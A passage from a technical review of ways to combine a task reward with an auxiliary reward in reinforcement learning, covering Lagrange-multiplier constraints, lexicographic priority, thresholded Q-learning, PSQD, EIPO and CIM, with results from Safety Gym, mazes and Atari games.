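Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. The ordinary rule produced oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most environments. Increasing K_I without adding a proportional term removed the oscillations, but the robots then earned less reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes. With a proportional term, oscillations on one four-legged-robot task mostly fell to the level of noise for K_I above 0.0001, and rewards stayed fairly high for K_I up to 0.1. K_I could therefore vary by a factor of several hundred on that task and still give a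 good result.

The relative speed of the two updates matters too. Paternain and colleagues prove convergence when the policy adapts much faster than the multiplier. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that this can't work, and simulates a two-action problem whose best policy takes each action half the time. With the slower multiplier, the policy kept swinging between always taking one action and always taking the other, but it converged when it adapted more slowly than the multiplier. The theorem and the simulation are compatible because the theorem concerns the dual value d(λ), which in the five-policy example can settle near 0.85 while the policy still jumps between B and C.

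The swings are larger when the policy responds late to the multipliers. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained a policy and multipliers together on the monitoring problem, one multiplier passed its critical value after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing during the delay, so the policy violated the constraint for longer.

If a policy oscillates during training, its final version depends on when training stops. One remedy is to save many versions and choose one at random for each attempt, which averages their behaviour. Averaging the parameters of neural networks instead generally gives a policy that behaves differently from that average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that storing the parameters of every saved version is impractical for large networks.

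Some algorithms guarantee that the final policy converges, a property called last-iterate convergence. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves it for two methods. The first adds a small regularisation term, such as a bonus for randomness, which breaks the tie in favour of one mixture but shifts the optimum slightly. The second, called optimistic, predicts where the policy and multiplier will go next and uses the gradient at that point for the actual step. It converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends the regularised approach to any number of constraints. Its proof assumes that each policy's expected returns are known exactly, whereas neural-network training has only noisy estimates of them.

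State augmentation, proposed by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues as a solution, uses the switching. The policy receives the multipliers as an additional input and learns the best behaviour for every value they might take. After training, the system keeps updating the multipliers as it runs, so they record how far it has fallen behind on each requirement. Under standard assumptions, the long-run averages meet the constraints with probability one, and the objective is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible distance between a reward and its threshold. In a simulation where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, all 100 test runs met all four requirements.

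State augmentation requires measuring the constrained reward after deployment. An agent can count its own tool calls, but it usually can't tell which of its answers were correct. The method therefore suits constraints on the auxiliary reward better than constraints on task success.

### A floor on the auxiliary or a floor on the task

The two versions of the constraint are very different for the designer, although the mathematics so far doesn't depend on which reward is the task. The table gives the best policy, including mixtures, for several floors. The multiplier applies to whichever reward has the floor.

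| Requirement | Best policy | Task success | Auxiliary score | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X ≥ 0.65 | half B, half C | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1/3 |
| X ≥ 0.95 | one quarter C, three quarters D | 0.425 | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| T ≥ 0.85 | half B, half C | 0.85 | 0.65 | 3 |
| T ≥ 0.75 | nine tenths C, one tenth D | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.4 |

An auxiliary floor of 0.65 and a task floor of 0.85 lead to the same mixture, as they should if both trace the same Pareto front. The two constraints differ when the designer chooses a bad number. An auxiliary floor of 0.95 cuts task success to less than half, even though the algorithm is working correctly and has found the best policy that meets the requirement. A task floor of 0.75 reduces task success more than a floor of 0.85 does, but not below the level the designer accepted.

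To set an auxiliary floor safely, the designer has to know roughly how much it reduces task success. Sometimes an outside limit determines the floor, such as a maximum average response time that a product must meet. Otherwise the designer can monitor the multiplier, which equals the task success lost per unit increase in the floor. Raising the floor by 0.01 reduces task success by about 0.003 when the multiplier is 1/3 and by 0.025 when it is 2.5. If the multiplier climbs to the higher level, the designer can lower the floor.

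To set a task floor, the designer must know how much task success is attainable. An earlier training run without the auxiliary reward can provide an estimate. The exploration algorithm EIPO instead trains a second policy on the task reward alone and requires the main policy to match that policy's task reward. In *CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022), simulated robots receive a novelty bonus while they learn tasks with rare rewards, and nobody knows at the start what the robots will achieve. Zheng and colleagues therefore adjust the constraint level during training according to the robot's progress. Their combined reward divides the novelty bonus by the multiplier once the multiplier exceeds 1, so the bonus counts for less as the task constraint becomes more pressing.

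### Thresholds that no policy can meet

If no policy reaches the threshold, the shortfall never goes away and the multiplier grows without limit. The effect on the task again depends on which reward is constrained. If the designer in the five-policy example requires an auxiliary score of 1.05, which no policy reaches, the multiplier eventually passes 2.5 and training settles on D, with a task success of 0.30. If the designer instead requires a task success of 0.95, the growing multiplier applies to the task, and training settles on A or B, both at 0.90. B has the higher weighted sum at every finite multiplier, so in theory an impossible task floor gives the same result as lexicographic priority, but the auxiliary's share of the reward becomes so small that training may not distinguish B from A in practice.

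Girgis and colleagues limit the growth of the multipliers by scaling the weights of the task reward and all the constraints to sum to 1. This keeps the numbers stable, but a constraint that the policy never meets can still take almost all of the weight.

A threshold can also be out of reach only at the start of training. With a task floor of 0.85, a step size of 0.05 and task success averaging 0.45 over the first 200 updates, the multiplier climbs to 200 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 4, above the correct value of 3. Since task success can exceed the floor by at most 0.05, the multiplier then falls by no more than 0.0025 per update and needs at least 400 updates to return to 3. Until then, the auxiliary reward has too little influence, which delays the gain in brevity but does not harm the task. If the floor were on the auxiliary reward instead, an overshooting multiplier would push task success down.

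To check in advance whether the threshold for a single constraint is attainable, designers can maximise the constrained reward alone and see whether it reaches the threshold, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes. With a task floor, this is an ordinary training run on the task. The post also shows that the check is NP-hard when there are two or more constraints and the system must behave deterministically, so no known efficient method works in all cases.

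### What an average leaves open

All these constraints apply to expected values, so a policy can satisfy them and still behave badly in many individual attempts. An agent limited to an average of 4 tool calls per attempt may make 2 calls in 90% of its attempts and 22 in the other 10%. A task floor of 0.85 permits a model to solve all the easy questions and give up on the hardest 15%. If success on hard questions matters in its own right, the designer needs a separate floor for them.

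A designer can control individual attempts by limiting how often they violate a rule. Girgis and colleagues use costs that are 1 if an attempt violates a rule and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of attempts with a violation. The designer can require, for example, that at most 5% of responses exceed 2,000 tokens. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also handles limits on conditional value at risk, the average cost in the worst few per cent of attempts. The method includes the cost so far in the agent's state, so the agent can act more cautiously as it uses up its budget. It also subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent violates the constraint.

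A requirement that must hold on every attempt is stricter still. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier approach that tracks the running total and gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent exceeds the limit. For tool calls or response length, a designer can get the same guarantee by stopping the agent at the limit. No comparable guarantee exists for task success, because even the best policy sometimes fails. An infinite penalty for failure would therefore make all policies equally bad.

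The guarantees also provide little information about the policy halfway through training. Stooke and colleagues consider robots that learn in the real world, where each violation during training can damage the robot or its surroundings. Their derivative term reduced such violations by raising the multiplier before the cost reached its limit. A language model harms nobody by briefly writing overlong answers in training, but if an auxiliary multiplier overshoots, the model may produce too few correct answers to learn from, so task success may stay low even after the multiplier returns to its proper value.

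### Choosing a threshold or choosing a weight

A weight is an exchange rate between two rewards, and its effect depends on which policies are available. A threshold instead specifies a level of one reward, in that reward's own units. Paternain and colleagues trained an agent to cross a simulated grid over one of two bridges, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, and the constraint required the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. A designer can state this requirement without knowing the map. A fixed penalty for using the bridge would have to exceed the reward lost by taking the detour, so the designer would first need to know the detour's length.

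Thresholds also make the result change more smoothly than weights do. In the five-policy example, raising the auxiliary floor from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers task success from 0.80 to 0.675. That is a large loss for a small change, but much smaller than the drop to 0.30 when the weight rises just above 2.5. With a task floor, an error of 0.05 in the threshold lowers task success by at most 0.05.

Fixed weights and constraints also respond differently to rescaling. If a programmer raises the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 10, an auxiliary weight of 1 has a tenth of its former influence, and the best policy in the example changes from C to B. An auxiliary floor of 0.65 still selects the half-and-half mixture, but the multiplier rises from 1/3 to 10/3. If the programmer rescales the constrained reward, the threshold has to change by the same factor, but this is only a conversion of units.

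However, rescaling the rewards does affect how training reaches the optimum. Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards in a Safety Gym task by 0.1 and by 10. The best policy stayed the same, but the multiplier and the costs changed very differently during training. To compensate, they would have had to scale the multiplier's starting value and step sizes by the same factor. When they instead scaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient at each update, training was nearly identical at all three scales. A designer who switches from weights to thresholds therefore still has to tune settings such as the multiplier's starting value and step sizes, but these no longer determine how much task success the system gives up at the optimum.

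Fixed weights have one advantage over constraints when the task changes. If the questions become harder and the best attainable success falls from 0.90 to 0.70, a task floor of 0.85 becomes impossible to meet and the auxiliary reward loses nearly all influence. A fixed weight keeps the same exchange rate between the two rewards, and the weighted problem always has a solution. To keep using a floor, the designer has to measure the best attainable success again and set the threshold relative to it.

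## Lexicographic priority: definition, algorithms and tests

Requiring a minimum task reward a fixed distance below the best attainable result becomes lexicographic priority when that distance shrinks to zero. The main attraction of this formulation is that the designer doesn't have to choose a weight or a threshold. However, because a learning algorithm works from noisy estimates, it needs a rule for when two values count as equal, and that rule usually includes a number the designer must choose.

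### The ranking and its best policy

Lexicographic order ranks any two policies, including suboptimal ones, by task reward and uses the auxiliary scores only to break ties. The five policies in the earlier example therefore rank B, A, E, C, D.

A designer can multiply either reward by a positive number without changing the ranking. This follows from a 1954 theorem by Hausner, which *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends to sequential decisions. Adding any multiple of the task reward to the auxiliary reward doesn't change the ranking either.

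A weighted sum can match this ranking if there are only a few policies. Among the five, any positive weight below 1/7 gives the order B, A, E, C, D. The limit is set by A and E, because E's task reward is 0.06 lower than A's and its auxiliary reward is 0.42 higher. The safe-weight bound also guarantees that a small enough weight selects the lexicographic optimum in a finite problem. But if random mixtures count as policies, no weight reproduces the ranking of all policies.

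Suppose a system follows C in a share q of its attempts and B in the rest. Its task success is 0.90 − 0.1q and its auxiliary score is 0.50 + 0.3q. Lexicographic priority ranks A above this mixture for every positive q, because A succeeds slightly more often. A weighted sum with auxiliary weight w ranks the mixture above A whenever q is below 3w, because the mixture's auxiliary score is at least 0.3 higher than A's. With a smaller positive w, the weighted sum still makes this error, but for mixtures that use C less often.

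The two results are compatible because B beats both A and the mixture under either rule. A small weight can rank the right policy first and still misorder some of the others. This matters during training, when an algorithm mostly compares policies that are not yet optimal. Even with a safe weight, an update can lower task success to increase the auxiliary reward, although the optimal policy under that weight still has the highest task success.

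Lexicographic priority violates the continuity axiom of expected-utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the expected value of a single number can represent someone's preferences among gambles exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. The first two require that any two gambles are comparable and that the comparisons are transitive. The third, independence, requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. The fourth, continuity, requires that if one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

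Lexicographic preferences violate continuity. B ranks above A and A above C, but any mixture of B and C that contains some C is worse than A. B alone is better than A, so no mixture is exactly as good as A. Hausner showed that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have a numerical representation, but it may need a list of numbers compared lexicographically.

No formula that outputs a single number, whether a weighted sum or something more complicated, can reproduce lexicographic priority over every combination of task reward and auxiliary score between 0 and 1. Suppose one did. For each task reward, the outputs at the lowest and highest auxiliary scores would be the ends of an interval. These intervals could not overlap, because a higher task reward always ranks higher, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are more task rewards between 0 and 1 than there are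 fractions, so no such formula exists.

Designers may not actually have lexicographic preferences. Shakerinava and colleagues derive a two-number ranking from an axiom they call "Safety First", under which any chance of a particular outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble that avoids it. That may be reasonable for a catastrophic accident, but it is less so for a wrong answer to a maths question, since most designers would accept one more wrong answer in a million to halve the length of all responses.

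### Thresholded Q-learning and its failures

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári brought lexicographic ordering into reinforcement learning in 1998. Their method adapts Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q(s, a) for each action and then prefers the action with the highest estimate. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Li and Czarnecki, gives the thresholded version, which clips the task value at a threshold τ before comparing actions:

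Q̂(s, a) = min(τ, Q(s, a))

With a threshold of 0.80, actions with task values of 0.85 and 0.95 both count as 0.80, so the auxiliary value decides between them. Li and Czarnecki instead used slack, which accepts any action whose value is within a set distance of the best value in that state.

Both rules judge single actions instead of whole policies. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) uses a small maze to show how this can stop an agent from ever reaching its goal. In a similar case, the goal is two moves away through a penalised square, or four moves away around it. Reaching the goal earns 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the auxiliary reward is a penalty for entering the penalised square.

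With a threshold of 1, only the last move onto the goal reaches the threshold, because discounting reduces the value of every earlier move. The agent therefore maximises the task reward alone and walks through the penalised square. Without discounting, every action has a value of 1 because the agent can still reach the goal later, so nothing makes it go there.

Slack doesn't solve the problem. The direct route has a value of 0.9 and the detour 0.9³ = 0.729, so the agent needs a slack of at least 0.171 to start the detour. But it can also wait a step by walking into the edge of the maze, then take the direct route, which has a value of 0.81. That is only 0.09 below the best value, so waiting is within the slack at this step and again at the next. Waiting never incurs a penalty, so the agent can wait forever.

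An auxiliary reward that favours finishing, such as a penalty for every step, gives the agent a reason to go to the goal. Tercan and Prabhu cite an undiscounted experiment by Vamplew and colleagues in which thresholded Q-learning succeeded for this reason. A reward for making few tool calls also discourages endless waiting if waiting uses up calls. A novelty bonus may instead give the agent a reason to put off finishing.

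Vamplew and colleagues also found that the method can fail when the higher-priority reward arrives during an episode and not only at its end. If an agent must keep its total penalty below 10 and has already incurred 9, an action with an expected further penalty of 5 still passes the test, because a Q-value includes only future rewards. The agent would need to include the running total in its state to avoid this.

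Tercan and Prabhu avoid Q-values by changing the policy's parameters directly. They increase task reward until it reaches its threshold, then remove the part of the auxiliary gradient that would reduce task reward and follow the rest. For example, if the task gradient is (1, 0) and the auxiliary gradient is (−1, 1), they are left with (0, 1). They tilt this direction slightly towards the task gradient because a finite step at right angles to the task gradient can still reduce task reward.

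Their algorithm solved mazes on which thresholded Q-learning fails, but not reliably. Seven of ten training runs found policies that succeeded in 90% of 100 episodes when the higher-priority reward was for avoiding bad squares, but only four of ten did when it was for reaching the goal. They used a simple and noisy policy-gradient method and expect more stable ones to do better.

### Restricting the choice of actions

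Skalse and colleagues developed a value-based and a policy-based family of algorithms. The value-based family keeps a separate Q-function for each reward. In each state, it narrows the choice to actions whose task value is within a tolerance τ of the best, then chooses among them by auxiliary value.

Suppose a question-answering agent estimates a 0.80 chance of success if it answers now, 0.81 if it searches first and 0.60 if it uses a calculator. With a tolerance of 0.02, answering and searching both qualify, and a reward for few tool calls favours answering. With a tolerance of zero, the agent searches. The algorithm also applies this restriction when it estimates future auxiliary rewards:

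X-value ← (1 − α) · old X-value + α · (auxiliary reward + γ · best next X-value among qualifying actions)

Here α is the learning rate. Without the restriction, the estimate might include brevity that the agent could gain only by later giving up on the task. Gábor and colleagues' 1998 algorithm is the special case with a tolerance of zero.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to the lexicographic optimum under five conditions. The states and actions must be finite in number, the rewards must be bounded, and either the discount factors must be below 1 or every policy must eventually end the episode. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, with suitably shrinking learning rates. The tolerance must be above zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions.

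The last condition presumably refers only to actions whose values differ. Taken literally, it would rule out exact ties, where the smallest difference is zero, but the auxiliary reward should decide those ties. A designer rarely knows the smallest difference between values that do differ. Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing the tolerance slowly during training. If the tolerance falls faster than the estimates converge, the algorithm can mistake an equally good action for an inferior one and exclude it.

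They also give a guarantee for any fixed tolerance when there are two rewards. The final loss of task reward is at most

τ / (1 − γ)

because the agent can give up τ at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a loss of 1.00, which is no protection at all for a success rate between 0 and 1. To limit the loss to 0.05, the tolerance must be 0.0005. The bound describes the worst case, and a real agent may lose far less, but it shows that slack per action and slack on the whole policy are very different numbers. Wray and colleagues proved convergence for suitably small slacks, which Tercan and Prabhu describe as generally too tight to express what users want.

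One method in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) still selects actions this way, minimising the expected number of norm violations first and maximising ordinary reward last.

### Policy gradients with a shrinking auxiliary weight

Once the task reward stops improving at a level k, the policy-based algorithms of Skalse and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier to maximise the auxiliary reward subject to T(π) ≥ k − τ. This is a constrained formulation with its threshold at the task optimum, and the algorithms find that threshold during training.

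To save time, it trains on both rewards together, with a larger learning rate for the task. If β_T and β_X are the two learning rates and λ is the multiplier, the policy moves in the direction

(β_T + λβ_X) · task gradient + β_X · auxiliary gradient

so the weight of the auxiliary relative to the task is

1 / (β_T/β_X + λ)

If the task's learning rate is 10 times the auxiliary's and the multiplier is 3, the auxiliary's weight is 1/13, or about 0.08. If the ratio of learning rates is 100, the weight is about 0.01. The theory requires this ratio to grow without limit. The policy therefore follows a weighted sum at any moment, but the auxiliary's weight falls towards zero as training continues.

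The tolerance τ also shrinks, but it must stay positive for the multiplier method to work. In the earlier continuous controller, with T = 1 − z² and X = z, a tolerance of 0.01 gives z = 0.1 and a multiplier of 5. A tolerance of 0.0001 gives z = 0.01 and a multiplier of 50, and at zero tolerance no finite multiplier is large enough. In the five-policy example, by contrast, any multiplier above 3 selects B.

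The convergence guarantee depends on the underlying algorithm. If the single-reward version finds a local optimum, the lexicographic version does too. Skalse and colleagues derive a local guarantee for an actor-critic method with finite states and simple value estimates, and a global one for proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with special two-layer networks whose width grows without limit. Neither guarantee covers a typical language-model training run. If learning stalls at a success rate of 0.60 when 0.90 is attainable, the algorithm protects only 0.60.

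### Experiments with safety first

Skalse and colleagues tested their lexicographic algorithms in three simulated environments, running each algorithm ten times in each. They ranked a safety cost first and performance second, so safety takes the place of the task reward here. They compared their algorithms with constrained ones such as RCPO, which, unlike the lexicographic algorithms, needs a cost limit from the designer. They set this limit at 10 in a cart-balancing task, 5 in a grid world and 1 at a simulated road junction.

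In the cart-balancing task, all the lexicographic algorithms learned fairly safe behaviour. The value-based algorithm earned the most reward among the safer methods, about as much as algorithms that ignored safety. The policy-gradient versions avoided costs more strictly but earned less reward.

In the grid world, the agent had to reach a goal without entering unsafe squares, and one step in ten moved it in a random direction. The policy-gradient versions earned the most reward, with safety similar to RCPO's. The value-based algorithm was the safest but earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the starting square. One possible cause is its tolerance, which was 5% of the best estimated value. If the safest action has an expected cost near zero, the tolerance is also near zero, so small errors in the cost estimates can exclude every action that leads to the goal.

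At the junction, an agent received a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm collided about as often as an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic ones still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this a graceful failure. The same behaviour would be less welcome if the first reward were for correct answers and the second for brevity, because a model that could not learn to answer correctly would still learn to give short answers.

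The value-based method was not very sensitive to slack in the cart-balancing task, the only environment where different values were tested. Performance changed gradually as the tolerance increased from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The main experiment still used different proportional tolerances across environments, with 0.1% for cart-balancing and 5% for the other two.

### Prioritised soft Q-decomposition

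When actions are continuous, such as the angles of a robot's joints, an algorithm cannot list them all and compare their values. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) introduces PSQD, a method for this case. It builds on soft Q-learning, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q), so several good actions keep a substantial chance of being chosen.

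The method first learns a Q-function for each subtask separately. An action belongs to the indifference space of the first subtask if its value is within ε of the best. An indicator c equals 1 inside this space and 0 outside it, and the method replaces the first subtask's reward with ln(c). This is 0 for permitted actions and minus infinity for the others. Adding it to the second subtask's value gives a policy proportional to

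c(s, a) · exp(Q₂(s, a))

Suppose a robot's collision-avoidance values are 0 for turning left, −0.2 for turning right and −8 for going straight, and ε is 0.5. Going straight is then forbidden. If the values for reaching the goal are 1, 2 and 5, in the same order, the robot turns right 73% of the time and left 27%, although going straight is best for reaching the goal.

Rietz and colleagues describe this as turning a lexicographic problem into one with a scalar reward. This is consistent with the continuity argument, because minus infinity is not a real number. The reward also depends on Q-values that the algorithm must learn first, so a designer could not write it down in advance.

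The separate Q-functions can be reused. In a two-dimensional navigation test, an agent had to reach the top of an area without touching an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. Combining the two Q-functions without further training produced no collisions, but the agent sometimes got stuck under the obstacle because its goal values were learned as if it could drive straight through. Rietz and colleagues then retrained the goal values on stored data, leaving out the forbidden actions. The agent learned to drive out and around the obstacle, and performed about as well as a path-planning program.

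Of six methods compared on the same test, only PSQD kept collisions at zero while learning to reach the goal. One of the other five subtracted 100 from the reward for every forbidden action instead of excluding it. The agent lost 5 for each step away from the goal area, so the penalty equalled the loss from 20 such steps, yet collisions still occurred. An agent has to try a penalised action to learn its penalty, whereas PSQD never takes an action it has classified as forbidden. Several of the other methods reached the goal more quickly by driving through the obstacle.

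PSQD also worked on a simulated robot arm with nine-dimensional actions. The arm avoided a forbidden region even before retraining, while a policy based on the plain sum of the two Q-functions moved through it. These tests favour the method in one respect, because the agent can learn to avoid an obstacle before it learns anything else. If the first subtask is to solve hard maths problems, its Q-values may remain inaccurate, which would make the indifference space inaccurate too.

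Rietz and colleagues say the main limitation is choosing ε. The lexicographic problem doesn't depend on reward scale, but ε is in units of the Q-values, so multiplying the first reward by 10 requires an ε ten times as large. *LPPG-RL* (2025) reports that PSQD can fail when the subtasks' Q-values differ in scale. It also criticises Skalse and colleagues' policy-based method and Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm for needing thresholds that designers must fit to the reward scale and tune repeatedly. Its own method uses a sequence of gradient projections and an exploration procedure that balances progress on the subtasks.

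### Ties, noise and slack

Strict priority fails when estimates are noisy, even if the true values tie exactly. Suppose policies A and B both succeed 90% of the time, and an algorithm estimates each success rate from 1,000 attempts. If it uses the auxiliary score, which favors B, only when the two success counts are equal, it will use that score about 3% of the time. Otherwise the ranking depends on chance, so the algorithm selects B only slightly more than half the time.

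A slack of 0.03 restores the auxiliary's influence. B's estimate falls more than 0.03 below A's only about 1% of the time, so B nearly always qualifies. E, whose true success rate is 0.84, comes within 0.03 of B only about 2% of the time. The same slack works badly with 100 attempts per policy, because B falls too far below A about 20% of the time and E comes within 0.03 of B about 30% of the time. A good slack must therefore be larger than the noise and smaller than the gap to the next policy. The designer can measure the noise but doesn't know the gap, the same problem that made a safe weight hard to calculate.

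An optimiser will also use any slack that lets it increase the auxiliary reward. If it can mix options, a slack of 0.03 leads it to choose B in 70% of attempts and C in 30%, with a true success rate of 0.87. The loss stays within the slack only if the slack applies to the whole policy and not to each action.

Without slack, the auxiliary reward may have no influence. The continuous controller has a single best setting for the task, z = 0, and strict priority selects it whatever the auxiliary reward is. Ties are much more common among single responses from a language model, since a long correct answer and a short correct answer both earn a task reward of 1. The methods of Leng and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues use these ties by imposing the priority order within a batch of responses.

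Wrong answers also tie with one another, so if all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, a strict lexicographic rule ranks them by brevity alone. This trains the model to give shorter wrong answers, a problem that gating prevents.

When the auxiliary reward is an exploration bonus, the effect of lexicographic priority depends on the algorithm. A value-based agent that has never found the task reward may estimate zero for every action, so it chooses by the novelty bonus and explores. After its first success, small differences in estimated task value can rule out actions it has hardly tried. An algorithm that waits for the task reward to stop improving before it uses the auxiliary reward does worse when the agent has had no successes. The task reward stays at zero, so the algorithm must either treat zero as the optimum or withhold the bonus that could have led to a first success.

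## Experiments in games and simulated control

In video games and physics simulators, researchers can train an agent many times with the same auxiliary reward and change only how they combine it with the task reward. The auxiliary reward is usually a novelty bonus or a hand-written reward for progress, and the constraint usually sets a minimum task reward. The experiments test how often a fixed weight harms task performance, and whether a learned multiplier prevents that harm with less tuning.

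### EIPO: a floor at the task optimum

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested a novelty bonus with a fixed weight in a small two-dimensional world. A goal at the top paid 1 for every step the agent spent there. Objects in a corridor at the bottom changed position in every episode, so they kept producing novelty bonuses. The bonus came from random network distillation (RND), which trains one neural network to predict the output of another, fixed network. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar scenes and improve with repetition, so new scenes earn a larger bonus. Over five runs with different random seeds, agents trained on the sum of the two rewards earned less task reward than agents with no bonus.

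Their remedy, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from the problem

maximise T(π) + w · X(π) subject to T(π) = T*

where T* is the best attainable task reward. Every policy that meets this constraint has the same T, so the problem is the same as lexicographic priority. Nobody knows T* in advance, however, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its current performance as a stand-in. The mixed policy, which also receives the bonus, learns from the reward

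(1 + λ) · task reward + w · novelty bonus

and the multiplier changes according to

λ ← max(0, λ − η · (T of the mixed policy − T of the task-only policy))

If the mixed policy falls behind, λ rises and the task counts for more. The bonus's weight relative to the task is w/(1 + λ). This is two thirds of the declared weight w at λ = 0.5, where training starts, and one fifth of it at λ = 4. The relative weight always stays above zero and never exceeds w.

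Training two policies separately would need twice as many games, so EIPO uses the games played by each policy to improve the other, in alternating stages. If the mixed policy discovers a source of points, the task-only policy can learn from it, which raises the minimum task score required of the mixed policy. The algorithm switches stages when the current one stops making progress, because Chen and colleagues found that switching at every iteration hurt performance. Sharing data works only while the two policies behave similarly, so the updates also limit how much they can differ.

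In the corridor world, EIPO earned more task reward than either alternative. Its multiplier fell for about the first 500,000 steps and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the goal. The agents without a bonus did slightly worse, possibly because some never reached the goal.

### Results on 61 Atari games

Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five seeds per method and game and about 49 million frames per run. They measured the probability that a run of one method scores higher than a run of another on the same game, counting a tie as half. The probability of beating training on the game score alone was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52) for RND with a fixed weight and 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67) for EIPO.

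The bonus helped in 30 games and hurt badly in some of the others, so the figure of 0.49 doesn't mean that it had no effect. The table gives mean scores for six games. The method in the fourth column also uses a fixed weight, but rescales the game score by its variability during training.

| Game | Game score only | Fixed weight | Fixed weight, rescaled score | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
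| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,146 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 48,303 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 50,798 |
| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 137,036 |

EIPO also rescales the score, so the fourth column is the fairer comparison. In *James Bond*, the plain fixed weight lost 70% of the score, but rescaling alone recovered all of it, and the constraint added a little more. In *Elevator Action*, rescaling barely helped, and the constraint raised the score from 12,121 points to 48,303.

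Another comparison method, Decoupled-RND, kept the mixed policy close to a task-only policy but left out the constraint. It did no better against task-only training than the rescaled fixed weight did, and it scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The gain therefore seems to come from the constraint and not just from training two similar policies.

EIPO still had a lower mean score than task-only training in 12 games, including losses of 14% in *Amidar* and 9% in *Crazy Climber*. Chance could explain some of these results, since most means come from about five runs. The floor may also have been too low, because it is set by a task-only policy that shares part of its network with the mixed policy and may learn less than a separately trained agent.

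In the 30 games where a fixed bonus helps, EIPO had the highest average score relative to task-only training, at 436 times, compared with 385 for the plain fixed weight. These averages are poor summaries because almost all of each comes from one game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Dividing 2,280 points by the task-only agent's 0.2 gives 11,400, which adds 380 to an average over 30 games. The median is more informative, at 1.22 for the plain fixed weight, 1.13 for EIPO and 1.05 for the fixed weight with rescaling. EIPO may therefore have given up some of the bonus's benefit in a typical game of this kind in exchange for being safer in other games, although the confidence intervals overlap.

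### Tuning the weight for each game

A designer could try to avoid the losses by choosing a different weight for each game. Chen and colleagues tested five weights in each of six games, basing them on the relative size of the bonus and the game score. The weight that made the two about equal ranged from 5 in *Time Pilot* and *Venture* to 388 in *Enduro*. Using that weight greatly improved the results in *James Bond* but worsened them in *Yars' Revenge*.

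The right weight was also hard to guess from knowledge of the game. Researchers think *James Bond* needs little exploration, yet a weight of 50 gave better results there than 0.1. EIPO outperformed the fixed weights even when Chen and colleagues tuned them for each game, which suggests that the weight needs to change during training.

Reducing the bonus's weight on a fixed schedule worked better than keeping it constant, but EIPO still beat this schedule with a probability of 0.59. In most games the multiplier rose over time, so the bonus faded as it would under a schedule. In *Carnival*, the multiplier fell late in training and the score jumped, which a schedule that only reduces the bonus could not reproduce.

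EIPO has its own settings, including the multiplier's starting value and step size. Chen and colleagues used the same values in all 61 games, so the method needed no tuning from game to game. When they kept these values but replaced RND with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards the agent for failing to predict the consequences of its actions, the gains across six games were less consistent.

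In *Kaboom*, the screen flashes a rapid series of bright colours when the player dies, so the agent earns a large novelty bonus for dying. EIPO reduced the resulting loss in score. In *Enduro*, where the ICM bonus conflicted even more strongly with the score, EIPO did poorly because it could not remove the bonus completely. RND worked well there, so a designer who changes the auxiliary reward may have to tune the multiplier again.

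### CIM: a floor that rises with the agent

Zheng and colleagues' Constrained Intrinsic Motivation (CIM), also from 2022, needs no second policy. At each update, it sets the floor on task reward to k times the task reward the agent earned at the previous update, with k greater than 1. Before the first success, both the task reward and the floor are zero, so the agent meets the constraint automatically and learns from the novelty bonus alone.

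After the first success, the agent can meet the floor only by improving by the factor k at every update. Suppose k is 1.1 and success has levelled off at 0.80. The floor is 0.88, so the shortfall is 0.08 at every update. With a step size of 1, a multiplier that starts at 1 reaches 9 after 100 updates. CIM divides the bonus by the multiplier, so the bonus falls to one ninth of its original size. Because the agent can't reach the floor, the bonus gradually disappears, and the designer doesn't need to know what level of success is attainable.

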